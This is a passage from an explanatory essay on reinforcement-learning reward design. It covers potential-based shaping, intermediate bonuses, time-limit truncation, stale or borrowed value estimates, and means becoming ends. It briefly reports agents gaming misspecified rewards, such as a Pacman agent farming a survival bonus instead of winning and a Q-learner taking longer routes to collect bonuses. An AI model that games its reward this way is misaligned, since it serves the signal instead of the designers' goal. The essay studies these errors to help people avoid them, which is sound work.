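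The solution is to set the potential to zero at the state where each episode stops. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it, just as a drawn game can end a friendly match but be an intermediate state in a tournament.

### A safe bonus is an estimate of implicit utility

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives potential-based bonuses, and the other instead starts with its estimate for every action in state s raised by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two make the same changes to their estimates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if they choose by comparing the estimates within a state, as almost all such agents do.

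This result clarifies the problem with the sponsor's bonus. A potential of 40 amounts to a first guess about what high camp will lead to, which the climber can correct with experience. A flat bonus of 40 changes what complete climbs are worth, so more experience will only make her more certain that she should set out.

It also suggests that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn beyond the next step. Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates of this value. In a grid where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is about minus the number of moves still needed.

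A poor potential cannot change which policy is best, but it can make that policy harder to find. Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The same repair works for curiosity bonuses, which designers use to make agents explore. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted such bonuses into potential-based form in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. In tests that included cliff walking, the conversion kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could also speed up training.

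### When plain bonuses help

Many designers still use plain bonuses, partly because a good potential is hard to write down. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) analyses when such bonuses save computation in problems with no randomness. The planner it studies sets every state's value to zero, then repeatedly recomputes each value from those of neighbouring states, so a reward at the goal spreads back one step per round.

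In one small grid, the goal is eight steps from the start, and the planner needs eight rounds to find the way. With rewards at two checkpoints, where the longest stretch is three steps, it needs three rounds, because it only has to look ahead as far as the next reward.

This assumes the agent collects each reward at most once. If every route also passes the same checkpoints in the same order, the agent still takes the shortest path. If the routes have different checkpoints, the agent may choose a longer one because that one gives more reward along the way.

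Zhai and colleagues tested this in a grid of locked doors, where each key picked up and each door opened earned 2 points and the shortest route took 12 steps. With a reward of 10 at the goal, Q-learning settled on a 24-step route that collected 12 points in bonuses. With a reward of 1,000, it averaged 12.2 steps and 4.5 points after the same amount of training. With their discount factor of 0.9, taking twelve extra steps lowers the present worth of the goal reward by about 2.3 when the reward is 10 and by about 225 when it is 1,000. The extra bonuses could make up for the delay only with the smaller reward.

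An experiment with Pacman shows both effects of bonuses. The agent wins by eating all the food pellets before a ghost catches it, and it receives 10 for winning and −10 for losing.

| Extra rewards | Games won after 500 training episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
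| 1 per pellet and 1 per move survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The agent can eat each pellet only once and has to eat them all to win, so the pellet bonuses mainly speed up learning. Without them, the agent eventually does almost as well. The survival bonus does lasting harm over the period tested, because the agent can earn it on every move without getting closer to winning. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, which usually caught it in the end.

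Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping repeatable rewards small compared with the final one. They cite a system that played the video game Dota 2, where a win earned 5, destroying a tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5, and gaining gold earned 0.006. This is a reasonable rule of thumb but not a guarantee, because collecting the 0.006 reward about 830 times earns as much as a win.

### Interruptions recorded as endings

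Another mistake makes a promising state look worthless. Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and start another one elsewhere, so the agent sees more varied situations. The task has not ended at that point, but if the program records the last state as terminal, the agent learns to expect no further reward from it.

For example, suppose a strong climber is learning what a summit attempt is worth, and her trainer calls off half of her attempts by radio soon after she leaves high camp, to save time. If she records 0 for each of these, her average is ½ × 70 + ½ × 0 = 35, so turning back, which is worth 40, looks better. If she records that 40 instead of 0, her average is 55, which is still too low. She should record the implicit utility of her position when the radio call came, which is about 70.

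Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the temporal-difference rule. After a step with reward r to a state s′, the target for the update is

- r, if the task has really ended;
- r + γV(s′) otherwise, including when the time limit has stopped the episode.

This method is called *partial-episode bootstrapping*, where "bootstrapping" means updating one estimate from another. A learner that averages complete episodes has no estimate to add at the cut-off. It could discard the interrupted episodes, but the longest episodes are the most likely to hit the limit, so the remaining ones may not be typical.

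Pardo and colleagues illustrate the error with a grid that has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, and training episodes stop after three steps. One step in three is therefore the last, and for that step the ordinary learner adds nothing for future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value it learns for a square not next to a goal is −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × (the value of the best neighbouring square).

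A square next to the large goal is worth 49. By this formula, squares two, three and four steps away are worth 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0. Without a time limit, they would be worth 47.5, 46.0 and 44.6. An agent four steps from the large goal and one step from the small one therefore chooses the small one, because heading there is worth 19 rather than 12.0. The ordinary learner always heads for the nearest goal, while the corrected one heads for the more valuable goal.

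The correction also helps on harder problems. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, using episodes of only 200 steps. With the correction, it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

Sometimes, though, the time limit is part of the task. The agent should then treat it as an ending, and the state has to include the time left. When the hopping robot's only aim was to get as far as possible before a fixed deadline, and it was given the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall. The fall has high explicit utility because it gains distance before the deadline, but very low implicit utility because it leaves the robot in a terrible position to continue. A designer therefore has to decide which task the robot is for before judging whether it has learned well.

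Recording the reason for every stop prevents the confusion and makes it possible to set the potential correctly at a cut-off. If the learner treats the cut-off as an ending, the potential there should be zero. If the learner carries a value estimate forward, the ordinary potential should stay, because the estimate already subtracts it.

### Borrowed values and out-of-date values

An agent that uses the right kind of value can still make a mistake by using another agent's value. For example, the weak climber who will try regardless makes this mistake by setting out because strong climbers value high camp at 70.

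Borrowing is safer if she treats the 70 only as a starting estimate and keeps learning. She will prefer going home once her estimate for high camp falls below 35. If she updates by a tenth of each error and her attempts average 30, this takes about twenty visits to high camp, or 25 climbs, with an average loss of 4 per climb. Her total loss would have been much smaller with a lower starting estimate.

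She can test the borrowed value sooner by comparing it with her own results. If she reaches the summit in only three of ten attempts, the figure of 70 is hard to believe, because a climber with a 0.7 chance does that badly in only about one in a hundred sets of ten. The test should use her own attempts, because strong climbers' attempts would confirm the 70 no matter how many she counted.

An agent's own values can also go out of date. Suppose another weak climber has learned that a summit attempt is worth 30 to her, so she sensibly turns back at high camp, which is worth 40. She then trains for a year and becomes as strong as the others. An attempt is now worth 70, but she still values it at 30 and keeps turning back. Going on from base camp therefore gives her 32 when it could give her 56.

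This mistake may last longer than overconfidence. A climber who overrates the summit attempt will find out when she makes it, but one who underrates it will never try, so she gets no evidence that her estimate is wrong. After any real change in an agent's abilities, some of the options it had rejected are therefore worth retrying, or at least recalculating. An agent that makes occasional random moves retries some of them without planning to, although in cliff walking such moves can send it over the edge.

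### Means that become ends

A person may save money to retire early, reach the sum she needs, and then keep working overtime because she has come to care about the balance itself. The money had high implicit utility because of what it would lead to, but she now treats it as worth ending up with.

Some contributors to online forums about AI argue that agents that learn may never distinguish means from ends. Such an agent learns to pursue both in the same way, from a signal of success. A child who buys ice cream from a van learns to chase the van as well as to enjoy the ice cream, and the signal doesn't mark either as the purpose. On this view, the words "means" and "end" fit only agents that plan steps towards a goal, and a fruit fly can learn from rewards without planning. Once an agent's training stops, its estimates stop changing, so it will continue to pursue whatever used to lead to success.

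Another argument from the same forums is that explicit utilities can be estimates too. The rules of chess give the worth of every ending, but nobody can write a formula that scores every possible outcome of a complicated aim in the world, so an agent with such an aim has to learn its utilities from examples. Experience can then change them. A planner that searches for the highest estimate will also tend to find outcomes whose estimates are too high, as happens with heuristic scores taken at face value.

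These arguments make it plausible that an agent need not hold its two kinds of value in separate places, but they don't show that the two kinds mean the same thing. An estimate of U is wrong if it misjudges how good an ending is, and correcting it takes better judgements about endings. An estimate of V is wrong if it mispredicts which endings will follow, and correcting it takes more experience of what happens next. A designer who confuses the two won't know whether to collect judgements or experience.

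An agent also has good reason to store the value of a means instead of recalculating it each time. A chess player who had to work out her queen's value from possible checkmates before every move would run out of time. In Gooen's terms, a precomputed value replaces an on-demand one. The effort saved can easily justify an occasional mistake. Suppose that recalculating a value uses up 2 units of utility, and that acting on an outdated one loses 20. If there is a 5% chance that the stored value is outdated, relying on it loses 1 unit on average, so the agent should not recalculate. If the chance is 20%, the average loss is 4 units, so the agent should recalculate.

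The person who keeps working overtime may therefore be using a sensible rule that nobody has prompted her to check. We can test this by breaking the connection between the means and the end. Suppose a storm closes the summit ridge, so that high camp is worth only 40, and going home is now worth 35. Going on is worth at most 0.8 × 40 = 32, so a climber who cares only about the endings should go home. If she goes on anyway, she may be relying on high camp's old value of 70, or she may have come to want high camp for its own sake.

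A friend can tell these apart by reminding her that the ridge is closed and asking again. If she changes her mind, her value was out of date. If she fully understands the situation and still wants to go, her explicit utilities have changed. She is then making no mistake by her present utilities, though her sponsor may think otherwise.

### Symptoms and checks

Simple checks can find many of these errors. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published research on self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of it. The checks below are specific to confusions between explicit and implicit utility.

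| Mistake | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for an intermediate state as if it were an ending | The agent keeps returning to the state, or its score rises while its endings get no better | Add up the bonuses around each loop, and score complete episodes by their endings alone |
| Leaving a potential at an ending | The agent prefers a worse ending once shaping begins | Set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops |
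| Recording an interruption as an ending | Learned values change when the training episodes get longer or shorter | Record why each episode stopped, and carry the estimate forward unless the task has ended |
| Borrowing another agent's values | Results fall short of the forecast again and again | Compare the forecast with the agent's own endings |
| Keeping values after the agent has improved | The agent never tries something it could now do | Retry or recalculate rejected options after a change in ability |
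| Pursuing a means as an end | The agent still seeks a state that no longer leads anywhere | Break the link, make sure the agent knows, and see whether it still seeks the state |
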